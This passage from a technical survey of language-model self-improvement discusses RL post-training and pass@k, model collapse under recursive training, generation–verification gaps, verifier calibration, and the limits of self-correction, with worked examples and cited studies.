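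The main reply is that the training runs were too short and let entropy collapse. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued this in *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning). Their method, as described in the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), loosens the clipping limits and adds a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model. It periodically replaces the reference model with the current one so that the penalty doesn't hold training near its starting point. Training continued for thousands of steps. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites this work, along with experiments by Yuan and colleagues on tasks that combine simpler skills, as evidence that training can produce behaviour the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling.

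Longer training alone is unlikely to prevent this narrowing, because coverage fell as training went on in Yue and colleagues' run. The penalty alone is also unlikely to prevent it, since in their tests it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Long training could plausibly work when it also protects entropy and renews the reference, but their experiments did not test that combination.

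Later tests have not settled the matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training but solved afterwards. The base model could also solve all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts at each. Longer training did produce a modest gain from reasoning, along with a much larger gain from formatting.

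*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) claims a larger benefit from training. In its experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model received dense rewards, which credit correct intermediate steps as well as the final result. A behaviour that the base model produced about 0.5% of the time rose to nearly 50%. Training that rewarded only full success failed. The dense rewards are an advance over ordinary training, but 256 samples from the base model would already include the behaviour at least once 72% of the time. The paper's stronger evidence is that another model joined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference ones.

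Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A softmax policy gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so training never makes a previously impossible answer possible. Suppose training raises a solution's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5. The ability would probably look new if the base model were given 256 attempts, since it would miss the solution 97% of the time, but not if it were given 100,000, since it would almost certainly find it. Pass@k can show that a model has gained or lost the ability to solve a problem within a practical number of attempts, but not whether the underlying method was absent before. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* adds that pass@k does not reveal which strategies a model uses, or whether they came from wider exploration or from selecting among existing ones.

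*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in a controlled setting, a model learned a new action after training on enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. The required count could be calculated before training, and it held across several algorithms and model sizes. If narrowing makes an action a hundred times rarer, the model would need about a hundred times as many groups in total to reach that count.

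Yue and colleagues did find one method that clearly widened coverage. A model trained on long solutions written by a stronger model beat its base model at every $k$ they tested. A loop running on its own outputs cannot use this method, because the solutions come from outside the loop.

### What resampling loses by chance

Take a model that does nothing except produce numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. Each round it produces 100 numbers, and maximum likelihood then fits a new Gaussian to them. There is no reward and no filter. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which is on average slightly smaller than the true variance:

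$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma_{t+1}^2\mid\sigma_t^2\big]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\sigma_t^2$$

With $n=100$, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the original. A few runs that keep a wide spread pull this average up, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

The mean also drifts. Each fit estimates it with a small error, and nothing in the process corrects that error. After 100 rounds, the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started, so a single run ends with a model that is both too narrow and centred in the wrong place.

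Individual answers can disappear. If an answer has probability 0.001, the probability that a sample of 1,000 answers doesn't include it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A model that copied the sample's frequencies exactly would then never produce that answer again. Real language models leave some probability on text that wasn't in the latest sample, so the answer would become very rare instead of impossible.

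Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this failure widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They showed it in simple statistical models and in language models trained on text from their predecessors. The rare parts of the original distribution disappeared first. Their term "model collapse" covers the whole decline, from this early loss to outputs that no longer resemble the original data.

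Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the result depended on throwing old data away. They kept the original data and added each round's outputs to it, and the models did not collapse. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each round adds $n$ numbers from the current model to the pool and refits the mean to everything in it. If the spread stays near $\sigma$, the new batch is one part in $t+1$ of the pool at round $t$, so its error shifts the mean by only $1/(t+1)$ as much. The variance of the mean's total error is then at most

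$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots\Big)\approx1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

however many rounds follow. If each batch replaced the last, the corresponding figure after 100 rounds would be $100\,\sigma^2/n$. Keeping old data stops this kind of decline, but it adds nothing that would make the model better than its original data.

Resampling does not explain why a loop with a large data set stalls after three rounds. One round of the DeepMind maths loop could use 75,000 solutions, and a Gaussian refitted to that many samples would lose about 0.004% of its variance in three rounds. The loss is more serious within a single problem, where the loop kept at most ten solutions. A method used in one in ten correct solutions would be missing from those ten 35% of the time. The method may still appear in solutions to other problems, so the model should lose it more slowly than this figure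 suggests.

### Does the collapse theorem cover loops with a verifier?

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, turns model collapse into a general argument against autonomous self-improvement. If $P$ is the true distribution and $Q_t$ the model's distribution at round $t$, the next model trains on

$$P'_t=\alpha_tP+(1-\alpha_t)Q_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of training signal from outside. Zenil argues that if this share fades to zero, variety decays and the model's mean drifts away from the truth. A further result concerns information. A model's own samples hold no information about the world that the model lacks, so training on them alone cannot add any.

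With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, whether the model converges to the truth depends on how fast the outside share fades. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the truth by $1-\alpha_t$, so the model converges only if the shares add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the distance after $T$ rounds is $1/(T+1)$ of what it was, and it shrinks to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error remains forever. Zenil instead distinguishes shares that stay above some fixed minimum from shares that fade to zero. That distinction does matter when training sets have a fixed size, because sampling noise then never shrinks and a fading share lets the mean wander further and further.

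The theorem does not cover a loop whose verifier checks answers against something outside the model. Zenil counts an output as outside signal if an external verifier has validated it. By that definition, the DeepMind maths loop trains only on outside signal, so $\alpha_t$ stays at 1. Each verdict can also carry up to one bit of information that the model did not have, so the argument about information no longer applies. But the formula doesn't guarantee that such a loop will work either. With $\alpha_t=1$, it predicts that the model will match the true distribution at once. That prediction is wrong because correct solutions picked from the model's own output are not fresh samples of everything people might write.

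Zenil states that the results do not rule out every form of recursive self-improvement, and treats loops with an independent evaluator as a separate case. But Zenil also remarks that the impossibility extends to any task whose truth is not encoded in a formal, executable environment, because learned verifiers would collapse too. This may be true of some learned verifiers, but the paper does not prove it.

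Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* criticises popular accounts for dropping these limits, but it overstates the point when it calls the result "a theorem about a system nobody is building". R-Zero treats its own most frequent answer as correct, so its rewards include no external check on correctness, and Wang and colleagues found that its accuracy declined. The theorem still describes only a similar system, because R-Zero selects among its outputs instead of copying them all.

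Theory that includes a verifier predicts a different course. Suppose the right answer is 1, the model starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the verifier slightly misjudges the target and favours numbers near 1.25. It gives each number $y$ the weight $e^{-(y-1.25)^2/2}$, and the model refits to the weighted samples. With unlimited samples, after $t$ rounds

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1.25\,t}{t+1},\qquad\text{variance}=\frac{1}{t+1}$$

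The mean moves to 0.63, 0.83, 0.94 and then exactly 1 in the fourth round. After that it overshoots and approaches 1.25, while the variance shrinks towards zero. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves a similar result for linear regression, where training on verified outputs helps at first but eventually draws the model to the verifier's estimate. A model trained this way takes on its verifier's errors, though it doesn't degenerate into noise.

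Even a perfect verifier does not preserve variety among correct answers. If ten kept solutions all use the same method, an answer key accepts all ten. It is therefore hard to agree fully with Chen and colleagues, who argue that weak verification causes model collapse and diversity collapse. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats model collapse as a limit separate from poor self-evaluation, a view that better fits the loss of equally correct methods.

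A developer who sees pass@k falling can find out which mechanism is responsible by training a second copy of the model on the same number of outputs, chosen at random instead of by score. If that copy narrows just as much, chance losses caused the narrowing, and drawing more samples or keeping earlier data should help. If only the copy trained on high-scoring outputs narrows, selection caused it. Selecting more outputs in the same way would then not help, and the developer would have to give rare successes more weight.

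## The gap between generating answers and checking them

Giving rare successes more weight helps only if the verifier can recognise them. In a closed loop, progress therefore depends on the model being better at judging answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues measure this advantage with the generation–verification gap, which is how much the answers improve when the model filters them.

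### What the gap measures

For one prompt $x$, let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of an output $y$. As before, $w$ is the weight that the verifier's score earns, and $\pi^{\text{kept}}$ is the policy $\pi$ reweighted by it. The gap for that prompt is

$$\text{gap}(x)=\mathbb E_{\pi^{\text{kept}}}[u]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[u]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_\pi(w,u)}{\mathbb E_\pi[w]}$$

The gap is positive exactly when better outputs tend to receive more weight. A round of self-improvement gains at least the average gap over all prompts, minus the largest loss the update can cause.

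Many verifiers simply accept or reject. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers to a problem are right, and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and $b$ of the wrong ones. Then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

When a model is right 40% of the time ($p$ = 40%), a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones keeps 32 right and 24 wrong answers out of every 100. Accuracy among the kept answers is 57%, a gap of 17 points. With the same verifier, the gap is only about 1 point when the model is right 1% of the time, and 4.7 points when it is right 90% of the time. A small gap can mean that the model had little room to improve, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the distance to a perfect score. For the model at 90%, the relative gap is 47%.

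One study measured this gap in models released in 2023 and 2024 by sampling 128 answers per prompt and asking the same model for one verdict on each. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gap was 1 to 4 points for most models when they wrote a critique before giving a verdict. It was almost zero for Llama-2 7B and two models with 0.5 billion parameters. When the models instead scored answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute.

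In tests that paired different models as generator and verifier, a stronger verifier widened the gap, but a stronger generator narrowed it because its remaining mistakes were harder to detect. The gap therefore tends to shrink in a self-improvement loop, since a round that improves the generator makes the next round's checking harder.

### When checking is easier than solving

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. With eight people there are 256 possible assignments. Solving by trial might mean examining all of them, whereas checking an answer means comparing just one with the statements. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this difference in effort a computational gap and distinguish it from two others. A factual gap resembles the difference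 between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. An aesthetic gap exists when a reader can recognise fine prose but not write it, although nobody can score such judgements objectively.

An easy checking procedure does not help a model that cannot carry it out. Checking a completed 4-by-4 Sudoku only requires confirming that every row, column and 2-by-2 block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Song and colleagues gave models 288 such puzzles, and only some of the largest benefited from checking their own solutions. Filtering raised accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% for Qwen-2 72B and from 1.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1 70B, but slightly lowered it for Llama-3 70B. Smaller models rarely produced a correct grid, but that alone does not explain why they didn't benefit, because a checker that applied the rules properly would find the correct grid even if the other 99 in a hundred were wrong. Song and colleagues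 suggest that during pretraining, models see many examples of people checking maths but few of people checking Sudoku.

For trivia, there was no useful gap at any model size. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of 3,610 factual questions correctly, and using the model to filter its own answers changed that by less than 0.3 points. No model gained as much as one point. A model that lacks the information to name a book's author also has little basis for checking its guess. Some calculations have the same problem, because the only way to check the result is to do the calculation again.

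### How persistent mistakes end the loop

A positive gap in one round is weak evidence of a gap in the next. Suppose a model is trained on the answers accepted by the verifier that raised accuracy from 40% to 57%, and learns to reproduce them perfectly. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, every answer passes again in the second round. The gap is then zero, even though 43% of the answers are wrong.

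If the mistakes are independent from round to round, the second round works as well as the first. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a/b$, which is 2 here. The odds start at 2:3 and rise to 4:3 after one round and 8:3 after two, so accuracy reaches 73%.

A real verifier probably makes both kinds of mistake. Suppose it always accepts a quarter of the wrong answers and accepts each of the others one time in five at random. It still accepts 40% of wrong answers in the first round. Suppose also that its verdicts on right answers are fixed. Accuracy then changes as follows:

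| Verifier's mistakes | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for each answer | 40.0% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Partly fixed | 40.0% | 57.1% | 65.6% | 67.6% | 68.1% |
| Fresh each time | 40.0% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 84.2% | 100% |

Running the verifier several times and averaging its results removes only its random mistakes, which slow the loop down. Its persistent mistakes remain, and they determine where the loop stops.

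Song and colleagues' results over repeated rounds look most like the middle row. They ran the loop on Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With written critiques, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and in four rounds on MATH, a harder set of problems. The gap did not last longer in larger models.

The gap closed faster when the model scored each answer by its probability of calling that answer "Correct" rather than "Incorrect", and it almost disappeared after one round. A model with given weights always assigns an answer the same probability, but it can write a different critique each time. So the comparison roughly fits the example, although the weights change between rounds. Song and colleagues also found that the probability scores pushed accuracy on individual questions towards extremes, which leaves less for later rounds to filter.

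Two further measurements suggest that models repeat their mistakes when asked to check the same answer again. Song and colleagues asked for 64 verdicts on each answer and found that the larger models nearly always repeated themselves. Verdicts could be consistent because they are correct, so this evidence is stronger alongside a measure of accuracy. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. With one of their prompts, Gemma 3 27B judged answers to Knights and Knaves puzzles correctly 72.8% of the time, and a majority vote over three verdicts was correct 73.3% of the time. If each verdict had the same independent chance of being wrong, the vote would have been correct about 82% of the time. The test used only 60 questions, but it gives little evidence that asking again removes the errors.

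Different checking methods make different mistakes. For Qwen-2 1.5B, filtering answers by the probability score alone gained 5.3 points and filtering by the 1-to-10 score gained 2.8, while keeping only answers that passed both gained 7.7. Combining methods can remove some persistent errors, but not those that the methods share.

### How close a closed loop comes to an oracle

Qi and colleagues compared closed loops with oracle training on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In most runs, they trained a model on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. The model wrote eight answers to each training puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. In the main setting, an answer counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts accepted it and as wrong if at least 60% rejected it. They discarded the rest. Training then made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected answers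 to the same puzzle.

The table shows Gemma 3 4B's accuracy in per cent. In the revision method, the model criticised and rewrote its answers, and was trained on pairs in which it rejected one version and accepted the next. The runs marked "easy, then harder" added a second stage on puzzles with four or five people.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
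| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Closed loop, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Closed loop with revision | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Closed loop, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Closed loop, easy, then harder | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| Oracle, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Oracle, easy, then harder | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

The oracle reached 53.3% after two stages of training, so a single closed round should be compared with its one-stage result of 46.6%. The closed loop achieved 62% of the oracle's gain in one round, and also 62% over two stages. The share was much lower for Qwen2.5-7B, where one closed round raised accuracy from 17.3% to 19.4%, while the oracle raised it to 30.6%.

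The loop was held back because the model's own verdicts did not pick out correct answers well enough, even though its samples still contained correct answers it could learn from. After one closed round, a second closed round reached at most 43.3%, while a round with an oracle as the verifier reached 53.2%. After two closed rounds, a third reached at most 44.1%, while an oracle round reached 52.6%.

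Even the small gain in the third round is doubtful. Qi and colleagues tried four levels of agreement between verdicts, and only one raised accuracy, from 43.3% to 44.1%. With the other three, accuracy fell to between 40.4% and 42.6%.

A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, came much closer to the result it got with an oracle. It started at 47.5% and reached 51.1% in one closed round, 52.8% with revision and 53.6% with the oracle. The last two results differ by less than the variation between test runs. But the oracle labelled only direct answers, while the revision method also trained the model on rewritten ones, so an oracle that judged both might have done better. The larger model also had less to gain, since the oracle improved it by 6 points, compared with nearly 16 for the smaller one.

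Revision can make right answers wrong, so it takes a fairly capable model to benefit from it. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4-billion-parameter model, one revision corrected 27 wrong answers and broke 12 right ones. With the 1-billion-parameter model, revision broke about as many answers as it corrected, giving no overall improvement.

Gains were smaller when the training problems had less clear-cut answers. Qi and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 20,000 samples from a collection that includes proofs and open-ended science questions. Its accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. They suspect the model could not reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but faulty one. They had no answer key for the training problems, so they could not tell whether this or a mismatch between the training and test problems limited the gain.

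### Sharpening and the solver–verifier model

Qi and colleagues read their results as support for sharpening. *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposed this account, in which a loop concentrates probability on outputs that the model already rates highly. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each round weights an answer by its current probability. The most likely answer rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two, whether or not it is right.

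At its limit, this kind of sharpening raises accuracy to the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct. It should improve success on the first attempt, but not help the model solve new problems when given many attempts. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 3 4B, whose pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1% over three rounds while its pass@32 barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%.

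Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict the whole course of a loop. Their two quantities are uncertainties, so lower values are better. $U_s$ is the average negative log-probability of the model's ordinary answers, and $U_v$ is the same average for answers that the model selects. To select one, it samples 16 answers, drops those it scores poorly, and takes the one with the lowest uncertainty per token. The gap $G=U_s-U_v$ drives both:

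$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta(kG-b)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rates at which solving and checking respond, and $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly the gap pushes. Sun and colleagues assume that solving improves faster, so $\alpha>\beta$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks exponentially:

$$G(t)=\frac bk+\Big(G_0-\frac bk\Big)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

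Both uncertainties approach their limits at the same rate. The gap settles at $b/k$, which need not be zero, and the solver's total improvement is

$$U_s(0)-U_s(\infty)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\Big(G_0-\frac bk\Big)$$

If the gap starts at 10 and ends at 2, the solver's uncertainty falls by 16 when $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. Raising $\beta$, the rate at which checking improves, to 1.5 doubles the reduction to 32, because the verifier stays ahead for longer. In this model, a loop can therefore go further if its checking improves along with its solving.

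Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs (passes through the training problems) for several small Phi and Llama models. The curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty for Phi-4-mini. This supports an exponential shape but is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, since many processes slow down in a similar way. In the table of verifier mistakes above, the surplus of wrong answers in the "partly fixed" row also shrinks exponentially, to a fifth of its size each round.

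The exponential law describes uncertainty, which does not always track accuracy. For most combinations of model and task, the two moved closely together. On competition-style maths, however, Phi-3.5-mini showed no clear relationship between uncertainty and accuracy, and in some runs its accuracy fell as it grew more certain. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model had selected wrong answers to which it assigned high probability. Training directly reduces the uncertainty of the selected answers, so a smooth fall in uncertainty does not by itself show that those answers are correct.

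The published results do not clearly separate these explanations. They can both be true, because sharpening concerns which answers gain probability and the solver–verifier model concerns how quickly the gain runs out. Sun and colleagues even build sharpening into their selection rule by choosing the answer with the lowest uncertainty. We would also expect a flat pass@32 from any filter that reweights existing answers, including a good one.

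A more informative test would measure accuracy only on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong. Accuracy on these problems should fall if the loop only reinforces the model's most common answers, but it could rise if the model's judgements of its answers contain information that its answer probabilities do not. An average over all problems hides this difference. The improvement on puzzles with six to eight people does not show which explanation is right either, because a correct answer given only 10% of the time can still be the most common one when the wrong answers are spread over dozens of alternatives.

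### Learning to solve and learning to check

The assumption that solving improves faster than checking has some direct support. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 models on the same maths problems for 1,000 steps. They rewarded one copy for solving problems and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions, which a program had labelled using reference answers. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests and accuracy in judging solutions written by another model, all in per cent.

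| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to check | Checking, before training | Checking, after training to solve | Checking, after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training models to check answers made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve did. In the two smaller models, training to solve barely improved checking or made it worse. This asymmetry was much weaker in the largest model, where both kinds of training improved checking by similar amounts. The asymmetry may fade as models get larger, but three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

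Learning to check solutions may help a model solve problems because each solution requires many small judgements. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,545 problems by giving models the opening of a solution into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The model trained to check recovered from the mistakes more often than the one trained to solve. At 7 billion parameters, its solutions averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for the model trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the highest average score at that size, 40.3%.

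A model's checking can also improve in a closed loop that trains it on solutions. Qi and colleagues took 100 answers to training puzzles, half of them right, and had Gemma 3 4B judge them before and after one round of closed-loop training. The share of its verdicts that were correct rose from 55% to 72%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 42% to 18%. This appears to contradict the idea that checking doesn't improve in such a loop, although training on pairs of accepted and rejected answers may itself teach some judgement. The model had also trained on these puzzles, so it may have recognised their answers. The second round still raised its score on the test puzzles by less than 3 points.

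Davidson and colleagues found that models learning new facts could tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the missing answers themselves. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. With enough training, most models closed the gap between the two abilities. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to state the invented ones but could still recognise many of them.

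After training on updated facts, the models stopped giving the old answers, but they still accepted both old and new answers when asked to verify them. The new training text contained no statement that the old answers were wrong. Such a model would let outdated answers through if it filtered text from an older model or another source.

The two studies asked models to check different things, which may explain why these results appear to conflict with the lack of a gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested models on wrong answers from other sources. Song and colleagues' models had to reject wrong answers that they had just produced and so had presumably rated as plausible. The gap on facts is also temporary. A model that has seen a fact too rarely can neither state nor recognise it, one that has seen it more can recognise it but not state it, and one that has seen it often can do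 both. Tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash followed this pattern. Basketball scores and share prices moved through these stages as coverage increased, while lottery numbers never reached the stage where the models could do both. A model's ability to recognise a fact stated by someone else is therefore weak evidence that it can correct its own mistakes about that fact.

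## Why self-verification fails on unfamiliar outputs

A verifier's measured error rates apply only to answers similar to those it was tested on. As a self-improvement loop takes on harder problems and trains on whatever scored well, its answers become less like the tested ones. The verifier may then rank answers wrongly, or it may rank them well but give misleading confidence estimates. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

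### Calibration and discrimination

A verifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it scores at 80%, 80% are correct. To measure how far it falls short, researchers sort $n$ answers into bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average score. Suppose a verifier scores 50 answers at 90%, and 35 of them are right. It scores another 50 at 60%, and 30 of those are right. Its confidence is 20 points too high on the first 50 and correct on the second, so the error is 10 points.

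Discrimination is the ability to score right answers above wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

A verifier can be well calibrated without being able to rank answers, and vice versa. If a model is right 40% of the time, a verifier that scores every answer at 40% is perfectly calibrated but can't help choose between answers. For the same model, a verifier that gives every right answer 52% and every wrong one 51% ranks them perfectly, but its scores are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is right. Its calibration error is 50 percentage points if the two scores fall in separate bins and 11 if they fall in the same bin, so published calibration errors are comparable only when they use the same bins.

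A loop that picks the best of several answers to one prompt only needs the verifier to rank those answers well, while a loop that keeps every answer above a fixed score also needs scores to be comparable across prompts. Suppose a verifier gives right and wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy problem, and 0.6 and 0.5 on a hard one. Picking the higher score works on both problems, but any cut-off low enough to keep the right answer to the hard problem also keeps the wrong answer to the easy one.

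A verifier can have a low overall calibration error and still be overconfident on unfamiliar problems. Suppose the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are right 95% of the time on familiar problems and 65% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds of problem are equally common, 80% of these answers are right overall, so the measured error is zero. If the self-improvement loop then moves on to only unfamiliar problems, the error rises to 15 percentage points, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

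### The same verdicts on harder problems

Take a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and give it 1,000 answers from models of different accuracy:

| Model's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The verifier distinguishes right from wrong answers equally well in all three rows, but it doesn't stay calibrated. An accepted answer is 90% likely to be right in the first row and 8% likely in the last. To keep 90% of accepted answers right when the model's accuracy is 1%, the verifier could accept only one in every thousand wrong answers. If the model never solves a problem, every answer the verifier accepts is wrong.

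Even in the last row, filtering raises accuracy eightfold, and someone checking answers by hand would have 108 to read instead of 1,000. But most of the accepted answers would still be wrong, so a model trained on them would learn mostly from mistakes.

Qi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with logic puzzles. One closed round raised their 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while their 4-billion-parameter model gained nearly 10 points. They suggest that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its verdicts carry more signal than noise. A smaller model is probably also a worse judge, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting accuracy.

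### Failed self-correction

The table assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the generator's. When one model plays both roles, a false belief that led it to a wrong answer can also lead it to accept that answer as correct.

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains from asking a model to review its own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of these gains to an oracle. The earlier experiments had stopped revising as soon as an answer matched the answer key, so the model never got the chance to spoil a right answer. Huang and colleagues removed the key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. They used school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions that need common sense (CommonSenseQA). Accuracy is in per cent:

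| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The GPT-4 figures without an oracle come from 200 questions per test, so a four-point fall means eight fewer correct answers. Llama-2 70B's score also fell, from 62.0% to 36.5% on the maths problems after two reviews.

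The oracle column also overstates the method's benefit. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that guessed among the remaining options each time the answer key rejected its answer would rise from 75.8% to 87.9% in two retries. That is close to the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its work.

Revision helps only if the model repairs more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. With a starting accuracy of $p$,

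$$\text{accuracy after}=p\,(1-\text{break rate})+(1-p)\,\text{repair rate}$$

When a model is 95.5% accurate, the share of wrong answers it fixes must be 21 times the share of right answers it breaks to keep its accuracy steady. So a good model working on easy problems can lose accuracy by reviewing its answers, even if it is fairly good at finding mistakes.

The wording of the prompts also affects the results. With a different review prompt, Llama-2 scored 58.0% on the maths test after one round of self-correction instead of 43.5%, but this was still below the score for its first answers. Some reported gains came from review prompts that contained better instructions than the original prompt. On a constrained writing task, an earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first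 answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the negative result, arguing that models can correct themselves if the prompt is unbiased and the sampling temperature is zero, which removes randomness from the output. Those conditions do not fully explain the disagreement, because Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, with a prompt saying that the answer might be correct or incorrect, and both models lost accuracy. The 2024 paper covers four models and six datasets but reports no error bars, and much of its analysis uses CommonSenseQA.

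### What reasoning models do now

Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, often checking their own work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five maths tests. They compared the first candidate answer in each solution with later ones. More than 90% of the later stretches of reasoning left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong one. Depending on the model, the reasoning after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

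Self-checking helps a little in these models, whereas it did harm in the 2023 models. A model should confirm a correct answer, so the 90% figure is not in itself a failure. The count also excludes any slips a model corrected before its first complete answer. More worryingly, the models checked more after a first answer on the easier tests than on the harder ones, where there were more mistakes to find.

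According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections concerned formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that models had trouble recovering from a wrong first step, particularly on complex problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote about as much after a correct first step as after an incorrect one, so the length of its later reasoning was a poor indicator of whether anything needed fixing.

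In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues report that almost every new system now critiques its outputs using an outside signal, such as running code or looking up a fact, and that papers on unaided self-correction have become rare. They note that, even without such a signal, a model can benefit somewhat from rechecking explicit constraints, such as a word limit, though it cannot reliably recheck open-ended reasoning.

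### The self-correction blind spot

A model that leaves its own error standing may lack the knowledge to see it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition the user's message contained the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error stood at the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The blind spot is

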